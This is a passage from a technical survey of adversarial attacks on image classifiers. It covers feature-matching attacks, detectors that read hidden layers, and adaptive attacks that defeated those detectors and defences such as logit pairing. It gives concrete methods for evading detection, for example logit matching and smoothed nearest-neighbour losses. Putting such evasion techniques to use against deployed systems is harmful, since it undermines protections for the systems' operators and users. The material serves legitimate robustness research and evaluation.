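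The formula doesn't include a class label, but the label still changes because the network computes $h(g(x'))$. If $g(x')$ is close enough to $g(x_g)$, the remaining layers produce nearly the same scores for both images. Across 100 random ImageNet pairs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Several other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

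The match was close in late layers and much looser in early ones. With a budget of 10/255, the average remaining distance to the guide was 12% of the original distance between source and guide in the last hidden layer, and 66% in the second convolutional layer. Raising the budget to 25/255 only reduced the second figure to 45%. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the features of an altered image, those from early layers looked more like the source and those from late layers more like the guide, although people could see no trace of the guide in the altered image itself.

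They also checked whether the copied features were typical of real photographs by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of the guide's neighbours. The feature adversary fitted this distribution well, but ordinary adversarial images, made with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, fitted the corresponding distribution badly. The ordinary images also kept more of the source's features. Of the units in the last hidden layer active for either the source or its altered version, 39% were active for both after an ordinary attack, but only 12% after feature matching. A defence that flags unusual features might therefore catch the ordinary attack and miss a feature adversary. Attackers later used feature matching against particular detectors.

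The linear account of adversarial examples doesn't explain these results well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced $g$ with its linear approximation around the source and optimised that, the resulting images never covered more than a fifth of the distance to the guide. Training doesn't obviously explain the results either. In a version of CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the attack left 12% of the distance to the guide in the last hidden layer at 10/255, the same as in the trained network. With ordinary random weights, it left 26%. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the architecture might be partly responsible.

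The method was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images. For some of these, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. One possible reason is that small changes had fewer inputs over which to add up. A CIFAR-10 network takes only 3,072 colour values, compared with about 155,000 for CaffeNet. Sabour and colleagues mentioned network depth and the type of image as other possible reasons, but didn't test them. They also didn't attack any defended networks.

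### Disrupting features to fool other networks

On average, 54% of the feature adversaries built on one network also fooled another, though the second network usually didn't give them the guide image's label. Attackers who must work from a substitute network depend on this kind of transfer, which is imperfect because ordinary attacks overfit to the substitute.

In 2019, Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, proposed a second stage to reduce this overfitting. The attacker first makes an ordinary adversarial image $x'$ on the substitute and records how it moved the features at one layer. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) then starts again from the clean image and pushes the features as far as possible in the same direction:

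$$\max_{x''}\; \big(g(x'') - g(x)\big)^{\top}\big(g(x') - g(x)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|x'' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The direction found by the first attack is only a rough guide to what will fool other networks, so it makes sense to follow it less exactly in exchange for a larger shift. Unlike a larger shift in pixels, a larger shift in a hidden layer need not be easier to see, because the pixel budget stays the same.

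Huang and colleagues compared twenty steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of the same attack followed by ten of ILA. On CIFAR-10, they used ResNet18, a small residual network, as the substitute and an iterative form of FGSM with momentum as the ordinary attack. Replacing the last ten steps with ILA lowered the accuracy of an unseen GoogLeNet from 45.1% to 37.7% and raised that of ResNet18 from 5.7% to 11.3%. The attack became weaker on the network it was built on and stronger on the others, as one would expect if ILA reduced overfitting.

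The gain was larger for images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which hardly transferred on their own. ILA cut GoogLeNet's accuracy on them from 90.6% to 57.3%. Some of that gain probably has little to do with hidden layers, because the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to keep its changes small, while ILA can use the whole budget. On ImageNet, however, ILA also improved an attack designed for transfer. At a budget of 0.06, it cut accuracy on an unseen Inception-v4 network from 36.3% to 15.2%.

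The choice of layer affects how well the attack transfers, and an attacker can make it without access to the target network. Huang and colleagues ran ILA once for each candidate layer and measured the ratio of the resulting feature shift to the shift under the first attack at every layer of the substitute. They chose the latest layer that still produced a peak in this ratio. For ResNet18, that layer gave the best transfer to all three unseen networks.

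Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, in *FDA*, also from 2019, dropped the reference image altogether. They had noticed that PGD often changes the label while leaving much of the original content in the features: pictures reconstructed from the features of a PGD image still looked like the clean photograph. Their Feature Disruptive Attack tries to destroy that content at every layer. At each position in the image, it divides the features of the clean image into those above the average across channels, which presumably support the current label, and those below it. It then maximises

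$$\sum_i \Big(\log \big\|a_i^{-}(x')\big\|_2 - \log \big\|a_i^{+}(x')\big\|_2\Big),$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the above-average and below-average features at layer $i$. This weakens the strong features and strengthens the weak ones. The objective contains no label and no class scores.

With full access to the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the feature attack changed 97.7% of labels, slightly fewer than PGD's 99.5%, but its new labels were much further from the original ones. The class that the network chose after PGD had ranked about 21st out of 1,000 on average before the attack, compared with about 413th for the feature attack. PGD often changes a label from one dog breed to another, and a count of changed labels doesn't distinguish this from a larger error.

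Ganeshan and colleagues tested the attack on an unseen model, the image-captioning program Show-and-Tell. Show-and-Tell was built on an Inception-v3 classifier that was then trained for two million more steps. The attackers used only the original classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The program's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103.2 on clean images to 48.0 under PGD and 4.9 under the feature attack. Captions for pure noise scored 2.8. This is strong evidence that the attack still works after further training and a change of task, but because the two models are related, it is an easier test than attacking an unrelated network.

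Disrupting features was sometimes a less effective way to change a label. One ImageNet network was adversarially trained with an added penalty on differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the feature attack fooled this network 80.0% of the time, while PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss fooled it 87.2% of the time.

### Attaching classifiers to hidden layers

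Some defended networks resist PGD because the loss at the output is nearly flat around each image, but their intermediate features may still change easily. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) used this to build a general white-box attack in *LAFEAT*. The attacker freezes the defended network and trains a small classifier on the output of each block of layers. Each classifier averages the features over the image and applies a single linear layer, so it takes little compute to train or run.

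The attacker then combines the logits of one hidden classifier with those of the real output. In simplified form, with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{z^{\text{out}}}{m^{\text{out}}} + \beta\,\frac{z^{\text{hid}}}{m^{\text{hid}}},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct class over the best wrong one. A version of PGD with momentum raises the cross-entropy loss of $z$. Dividing by the lead keeps the softmax from saturating, the problem that had hidden the gradients of distilled networks. Once the hidden classifier gives a wrong label, the attack ignores it and concentrates on the output. The most vulnerable place was usually the second-to-last block, but the best $\beta$ varied from one defence to another, so Yu and colleagues tried several values.

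They attacked 20 published CIFAR-10 defences at the budgets for which their designers had claimed robustness, all about 8/255. They compared the results with those of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that serves as the common test of robust accuracy. These defences illustrate the range of results:

| Defence | What it adds | Claimed accuracy | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | more images for adversarial training | 62.5% | 59.5% | 59.4% |
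| Feature scattering | training images chosen to move the features | 60.6% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Neural level sets | a substitute objective for adversarial training | 79.7% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | a network that generates the training attacks | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Manifold regularisation | a penalty meant to smooth the loss | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Prototype conformity loss | a restriction on hidden features | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

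The last two defences had almost no robustness left. These results refute the original claims, because the attack kept to the designers' own budgets. Most of the loss of accuracy didn't depend on hidden layers, since AutoAttack, which uses only the network's outputs, had already exposed the same failures. LAFEAT lowered accuracy further on all 20 defences, but by at most 2.3 percentage points, and by about 0.2 points or less on 12 of them.

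LAFEAT had a clearer advantage in speed. On four defences, it needed between 4 and 160 steps to outperform 1,000 steps of one of AutoAttack's strongest components. Yu and colleagues also tested different combinations of their attack's parts against 14 defences. Whichever combination they started with, adding the hidden classifier reduced accuracy more than adding any other part.

To try to strengthen the hidden layers, Yu and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks with ordinary PGD adversarial training, and in one of them they also applied it to classifiers on the hidden blocks. Under the strongest attack in this experiment, robust accuracy was 41.05% without the extra training and 41.26% with it. They took this as an improvement, but a gap of 0.2 points between two single networks could easily be chance. Clean accuracy rose much more, from 79.6% to 83.5%. Using hidden features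 in the attack lowered the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained network only from 41.21% to 41.05%, so plain adversarial training had apparently left little extra weakness in the features for this attack to exploit.

AutoAttack remains the common test in 2026, but none of its four attacks targets hidden layers. Anyone checking whether a defence has merely flattened the loss at the output therefore has to add a separate feature attack.

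### Measuring the budget in features

All of these attacks kept the usual limit on pixels, and used features only to decide how to spend it. An attacker can instead limit the change to the features and leave the pixels free. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, defined such attacks with an encoder $e$, which turns an image into features, and a decoder $d$, which turns features back into an image:

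$$\max_{a\in A}\; L\big(\theta,\, d(a(e(x))),\, y\big).$$

Here $a$ is a change to the features and $A$ is the set of permitted changes. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary pixel attacks, in which the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged, so $A$ alone determines what the attacker may do.

Xu and colleagues restricted $A$ to changes of style. Their encoder consisted of the early layers of VGG-19, a standard image network. Research on style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, had treated the mean and spread of each feature channel as its style and the pattern that remains as its content. If channel $c$ has features $B_c$ with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the attack replaces them with

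$$B'_c = \sigma'_c\,\frac{B_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu'_c.$$

The attack searches for values of $\mu'_c$ and $\sigma'_c$ that make the classifier fail. A decoder then turns the altered features into a picture with, for example, different colours or sharper outlines. Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on pairs of images from the same class, treating the differences within each pair as differences of style.

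In the attack's published examples, the largest change to a single colour value ranged from 121/255 to 192/255. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network with feature-denoising blocks to 1.25%, and the detection rate of a CIFAR-10 detector to 0.04%.

Unlike LAFEAT's figures, these don't refute the defences, because a claim of robustness at 8/255 doesn't cover an image in which a colour value has moved by 121 steps. Xu and colleagues wrote that they intended to show only that feature space needs new defences, not that their attack was superior. Their result shows that the defences gave little protection outside the pixel budget.

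Enlarging the pixel budget wouldn't solve the problem. Three of the four examples changed some colour value by more than half its range, and a budget that large would also let the attacker replace any image with flat grey. A useful claim about style changes would therefore need a different kind of limit, and evidence that people still see images within that limit as members of their original class.

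Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, tried to set a tighter limit in 2022. They bounded individual features instead of a channel's mean and spread. A fixed bound works badly, because a change of 1 may matter a great deal to a feature near 0 and hardly at all to the same feature at 15. They therefore measured each change by how many training images it would overtake. If $C_i(y)$ is the share of training images on which feature $i$ is at most $y$, an attacked image may move that feature from $y_i$ to any $y'_i$ with

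$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-q,\,0)\big)\;\le\; y'_i \;\le\; C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+q,\,1)\big).$$

If $q = 0.1$ and a feature follows a normal distribution, the feature may move by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction from its average value. From two standard deviations above the average, it may fall by 0.84 standard deviations or rise as far as the highest value in the training set.

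Xu and colleagues placed the limit just before the ReLU, because a limit after it would not restrict changes from one negative value to another. In a residual network, where a shortcut carries features around some of the layers, the limit also has to cover the shortcut. Xu and colleagues used a penalty that grows as a feature leaves its range, because a strict barrier caused numerical errors when inactive units suddenly became active.

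One of their examples changed a colour value by up to 58/255, which is less than the style attack did but still far outside the usual pixel budget. They reported that existing adversarial training had little effect on the attack. In their human study, people could not easily pick out the altered images within a short time, even at an attack success rate of 95%, but they could easily recognise images from the earlier style attack at a success rate of 80%. This weakens the 2021 claim that the style changes looked natural, and therefore also the argument that the style attack stayed within a limit a defender ought to accept.

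Both methods use one network's features as a stand-in for human perception. This is risky because, as Sabour and colleagues had already shown, two pictures can have nearly the same late features and look completely different to a person. Early features are harder to match this way, and the decoder and the bounds on individual features restrict the attacker further. But neither method guarantees that a small change in features will look small to a person, so a defence with a feature budget would still need human tests to support it.

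## 2017–2025: Detectors that read hidden layers

By 2017, many researchers had switched to detecting and rejecting adversarial images instead of trying to label them correctly. A detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score crosses a threshold. Many detectors compute this score from the features in the classifier's hidden layers. They assume that an attacker who gets an image of a cat classified as a truck barely changes the pixels but moves the features to values that are unusual for real images of either cats or trucks.

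A detector can fail in two ways, so researchers need two figures to judge it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images it rejects. Moving the threshold usually raises or lowers both rates. Some papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

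### What the detectors measure

One of the first scores was density. Feinman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), asked how many training images have last-layer features close to those of the new image. If the network gives image $x$ the label $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, the density is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|g(x)-g(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

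The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale of distance. With $\sigma = 1$, a training image at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 to the sum, and one at distance 2 adds only 0.02. If the network classifies an image as a truck but few trucks in the training set have similar features, the density is low and the detector rejects the image. Feinman and colleagues combined the density score with a second score based on dropout, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run many times with a different random selection of hidden units switched off each time. The combined detector reached an AUC of 90% or more in some cases.

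Metzen and colleagues attached a small second network to a hidden layer of the classifier and trained this network to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density could miss some attacks, because a normal image and an adversarial one can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance. They measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a region with $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$, so in a high-dimensional region most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates $m$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

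$$\hat m(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k/r_i\big)}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local dimensionality estimate of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial images, because an attacker can change every pixel independently, which moves the image off the lower-dimensional surface where natural images lie. Their detector computed one estimate per layer and combined them with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 98.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 93.8% for density and dropout together. Its AUC was only 82.4% against adversarial images made with a single gradient step.

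Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. Every class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(g(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(g(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

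The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. A deviation of 2 adds 16 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, their detector rejected 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images, against 82.9% for LID. This attack, like FGSM and two other standard attacks they tested, takes account of the classifier but not the detector.

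*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced a method that compares an image with the training data at every layer of the network. At each layer, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar features and counts their labels. A normal picture of a truck should have mostly trucks as neighbours throughout, whereas an adversarial image might have cats as neighbours in early layers and trucks in late ones. The method computes a credibility score by comparing the disagreement among the labels with the disagreement found on a separate set of normal images.

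### Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, taken from seven papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Six of the detectors examined or blurred the pixels, compared whole sets of images, or used a network trained to recognise adversarial images directly. The other four read or disturbed hidden layers.

Each detector faced up to three attackers. The weakest didn't know that a detector existed and attacked only the classifier. The second knew the type of detector but not its parameters, and had to train a substitute on different data. The strongest knew all the detector's parameters. All three used the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because this attack has no fixed budget, a detector could be useful by forcing the attacker to make a larger change.

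| Detector | What it reads | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector network | one block of a residual network | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, 28% false positives | evades it with a 34% larger change |
| Chain of linear classifiers | main directions of variation in each convolutional layer | false positives of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | no separate result |
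| Density | last hidden layer | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: average change rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout variation | outputs with hidden units switched off | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; the change rises from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |

Some of these detectors failed even when the attacker did not try to evade them. The small detector network had caught 99% of images from FGSM and a simple pixel attack, but Carlini and Wagner had trouble training it to recognise their stronger attack. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the images they came from, so an attacked image can look more typical of its new class than the original did of its own.

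To evade the small detector network, they merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". Let $Z_D$ be the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects an image. The merged function keeps the classifier's logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ and adds

$$Z_{N+1}(x) = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_j(x).$$

If the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector rejects the image. A standard targeted attack on the merged function therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The formula also keeps the new logit on a similar scale to the others, which helps the attack balance success against the size of the change to the image.

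To evade the density detector, researchers added a penalty on low density to the attack's loss. The penalty fell to zero once the image's density exceeded that of half the training images, so they didn't have to make the image unusually typical. They first made an ordinary adversarial image and then altered it until the detector accepted it.

Their first attempt on the dropout detector failed, with 60% of the images still caught. The detector computed its score from softmax probabilities, which made the merged function hard to optimise. They replaced that function with the usual loss on the logits, averaged over a set of networks that each had a different fixed selection of units switched off. An image that fools nearly every version of the network also produces little variation between them, so the detector accepts it. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have looked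 much stronger than it was.

Keeping the detector's details secret added little protection. An attacker with only 5% of the MNIST training data, none of which the defender had used, could evade the density detector without changing images more than an attacker who knew its details. Images built to evade one dropout detector also evaded another in 90% of attempts, and in 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

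A detector may also rely on a quirk of its dataset. One of the pixel-based methods separated adversarial digits from normal ones because the borders of MNIST images are almost always exactly black, while ordinary attacks leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. They considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. Evading it required larger changes to the images, which were close to visible on MNIST but still imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

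### How local intrinsic dimensionality and nearest neighbours failed

Ma and colleagues knew of this study and ran a similar test on LID. They added a penalty on high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on 95.7% to 100% of images when it used only one. They wrote that their main aim was to describe adversarial images, and left attacks of varying confidence to later work.

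The LID detector was one of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers who reviewed those defences explained that the adaptive attack had failed because the gradient of the LID penalty was a poor guide to how the image should be changed. The gradient reflects distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, but other training images become its nearest neighbours once the image moves.

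The reviewers avoided this gradient by attacking the bare classifier and ignoring the detector. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally stops as soon as the target class takes the lead, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes. The reviewers instead required the target's logit to lead by a margin $\kappa$, which produced high-confidence adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255, these images reduced accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The high LID values had apparently come from attacks that stop near a boundary.

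In separate work, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also varied the confidence of the attack. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* reports that LID was ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network, so an attacker without access to the defended model could also get past it.

Deep k-nearest neighbours also blocks the usual gradient, because each training image's vote is all or nothing, depending on whether it is among the nearest neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel had tested their method with feature adversaries that copied another image's first-layer features. Matching one particular image is stricter than necessary, because the adversarial image only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

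Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced each all-or-nothing vote with a smooth curve. They took training images $x_i$ of the wrong class that were already fairly close to the original and minimised

$$\sum_i\sum_l \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-4\,(\|g_l(x_i)-g_l(x')\|_2-\eta_l)\big)},$$

where $g_l$ gives the features at layer $l$ and $\eta_l$ is the typical distance within which a neighbour gets a vote. Each term is near 0 when $x_i$ lies well within that distance and near 1 when it lies well outside. In both cases the curve is almost flat, so the attack puts most of its effort into neighbours close to the limit, where a small move can win a vote.

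On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's own attack left accuracy at 88.9%, while the smooth version reduced it to 17.4%. The attacked digits had an average credibility of 0.10, compared with 0.66 for clean ones, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that credibility could not filter out their attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on clean digits. When they limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, accuracy fell to 0.6% and average credibility was 0.38. A person might read a few of the altered digits differently, such as a 4 whose closed top made it look like a 9, so the measured accuracy slightly overstates the method's weakness. A follow-up paper, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), described an attack that succeeded more often and needed smaller changes.

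### Matching the logits of a clean image

Each of these breaks needed a new idea about one detector, but a more general attack is possible. A feature-based detector computes some function $D(g(x))$ of an image's features $g(x)$ and accepts most clean images. If an attacker can make $g(x')$ equal to $g(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is a clean image from another class, the detector gives both images the same score, whatever $D$ is.

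Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which broke thirteen published defences, used this against two of them. One was *The Odds are Odd*, a detector by Roth and colleagues that tests how stable the logits are when it adds random noise to the image. Let $m(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over some other class, measured in logits. With noise $\delta$, the detector computes

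$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m(x+\delta)\big],$$

the average amount of the lead that noise removes. It rejects the image if this loss is above a threshold for any of the other classes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 3:

| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | accepted |
| PGD image | 40 | 32 | 8 | rejected |
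| Smallest successful change | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 | rejected |
| Logits copied from a clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | accepted |

Noise reduces the top class's lead by a fifth in both the clean image and the PGD image. PGD makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can, so a lead of 40 drops by 8, which exceeds the threshold. The Carlini-Wagner attack leaves too small a lead. It stops just past the boundary, where a little noise is enough to restore the original label. An adversarial image with the same lead as an ordinary clean image avoids both problems.

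Roth and colleagues had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise needed thousands of runs of the network per image and caught only 10%. Any of the ten tests can reject a normal image, so the designers have to relax each threshold to keep the false positive rate fixed.

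Copying the logits doesn't guarantee that they will still match after noise is added. If the lead in the example fell from 10 to 5 instead of 8, the detector would reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching objective over many random draws of noise, and detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate on normal images. Roth and colleagues had also tested an attack that averaged over noise, but with the usual PGD objective, which made the wrong label more stable but still produced an abnormally large lead.

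The other defence, by Li and colleagues, was a generative classifier, which models how images of each class arise and picks the class that best explains the image, whereas an ordinary classifier goes directly from image to label. It combined three networks, random sampling and four terms for each class, and it rejected images whose class probabilities looked unusual. On CIFAR-10 it took its input from a hidden layer of an already trained VGG network instead of from pixels.

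Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught just 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Attempts to lower the detector's score directly were slow and unsuccessful. They then noticed that the whole defence depended on the VGG features. Matching an image's features to those of a clean image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector in 100% of cases, without having to attack the complicated later parts of the defence.

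The MNIST version had no such feature extractor, and each attack on it had about a 90% chance of success. Some of the failures came from the classifier's randomness, which made it mislabel clean digits about 5% to 10% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, another attack succeeded on every image.

Matching features at one layer protects the attacker only from detectors that read that layer or later ones. Sabour and colleagues matched late features much more closely than early ones, so a detector that also reads early layers may still detect a difference. However, the attacks on LID and nearest neighbours succeeded even though both defences read every layer.

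### Planting a trace in advance

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues tried to choose in advance what trace an attack would leave. During training they planted "trapdoors", patterns that make the network give a particular label to any image containing them. A gradient attack aimed at that label will tend to find the trapdoor because it is an easy way to produce the label. The attacked image then has features similar to those the trapdoor produces, so the detector rejects it.

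In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, published the same year, Carlini reduced the detection rate of the basic version to 0% without exceeding the original limits on the size of the change. Shan and colleagues then amended the defence in the conference version of their paper to resist this attack. Carlini's result does not show whether the amended version can also be broken.

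### Two detectors from 2025

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, detected adversarial images by tracking an image's features through the blocks of a network and comparing them with the average features of each class. A clean image's features should stay close to the average for its class, while an adversarial image's features have to move from one class towards another and so match neither well. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 80.3% of adversarial images with one residual network, and the paper reported 82.8% detection accuracy with another. The method guesses the labels of rejected images from the middle layers.

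With the second network, this gave 46.1% accuracy on adversarial images and 80.0% on clean ones, compared with 50.7% and 78.5% for adversarial training. The comparison doesn't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary networks have a hidden robustness of their own. They made the adversarial images with twenty steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, aimed at the classifier's output. They report no attack on the similarity scores or on the middle layers that supply the new label. The adversarially trained network had no separate detector, so the same attack covered its whole defence. The similarity score is a smooth function of the features, so an attacker could add it to the loss, much as Carlini and Wagner did with density.

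Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, avoided hidden layers because they considered detectors built on them too dependent on one model. Despite its name, FeatureLens works in input space. It computes 51 statistics from the image, such as the strength of fine detail and the direction of edges, and gives them to a small classifier. Accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test images came from the same kind of attack, and 86.2% to 99.6% when they came from different kinds. The tests used FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Good results on unfamiliar attacks are useful, but LID also generalised from single-step images to stronger standard attacks, and high-confidence adversarial images later evaded it.

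### When detection could still help

A detector may be worthwhile against attackers who don't know about it or who reuse ready-made images. The dropout detector caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 under those conditions. Even then, false positives can make a detector impractical. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of normal images will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. The small detector network, which caught 81% of attacks and wrongly rejected 28% of normal images, would raise about 345. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which makes the burden of false alarms easier to judge.

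How well a detector resists an attacker who knows how it works depends largely on how easily the attacker can change the features it reads. Logit matching worked against *The Odds are Odd* because that paper's classifier had only ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that it is hard to change an image so that its logits match those of another class when the network is adversarially trained. They therefore expect logit matching to fail if the same detector reads an adversarially trained network, but they leave open whether another attack would succeed.

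If that combination did prove robust, the detector alone could not explain the robustness, since it had offered no protection on an ordinary network. A fair comparison of the same network with and without the detector would also have to count as an error every normal image that the detector rejects.

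## 2018–2020: Training and building networks for stable features

Around 2018, several groups began to change the classifier's features so that an attack would move them less or different classes would lie further apart. Detectors, by contrast, leave the features unchanged and look for signs of tampering. Most of these groups also used adversarial training, so the useful comparison is again with a network that had adversarial training alone.

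### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. They reported that the method of Mądry and colleagues kept only 1.5% accuracy there under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Their own method penalises the network for giving different logits to a clean image and its adversarial version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write the objective as

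$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(Z(x),\, Z(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\delta^*$ is the change that the training attack finds. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the classification loss as covering adversarial images too. With the penalty, Kannan and colleagues claimed 27.9% accuracy.

Clean logit pairing needs no adversarial images. It penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, and surprisingly this also seemed to help. Two random ImageNet images almost always show different things, so the penalty is very unlikely to work by teaching the network that they are alike. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to keep all logits small. A follow-up method, logit squeezing, penalised the size of the logits directly and also raised measured robustness. But small logits alone can't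 remove adversarial examples, and neither could the large logits produced by defensive distillation.

Engstrom and colleagues started from the defence's own evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps. Accuracy dropped considerably at 100 steps. With up to 1,000 steps, it was 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 98.6% of cases. The loss around an image was often lower and bumpier than in an undefended network, so PGD needed more steps to increase it.

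They pointed to two differences from the min-max problem that adversarial training tries to solve. The objective rewards low loss on clean images, and the training attack aims at a particular wrong label rather than maximizing the loss on the correct label.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The attack therefore refuted the released version of the defence but did not test the published 27.9%. Later that year, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) raised the problem of misleading gradients for logit pairing in general.

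### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps, which show the value of one feature at every position in an image, for clean and attacked photographs. A typical map was active mainly around the object in the clean photograph, but also across the background in the attacked version. They treated this extra activity as noise and added blocks between the network's layers to average it away.

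Their best block uses non-local means, an old method for cleaning up photographs. It replaces the features $u_i$ at position $i$ with an average over all positions $j$, weighted by how similar the features there are:

$$\hat u_i = \frac{1}{C(u)}\sum_j w(u_i,u_j)\,u_j, \qquad w(u_i,u_j)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\theta(u_i)^\top\phi(u_j)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

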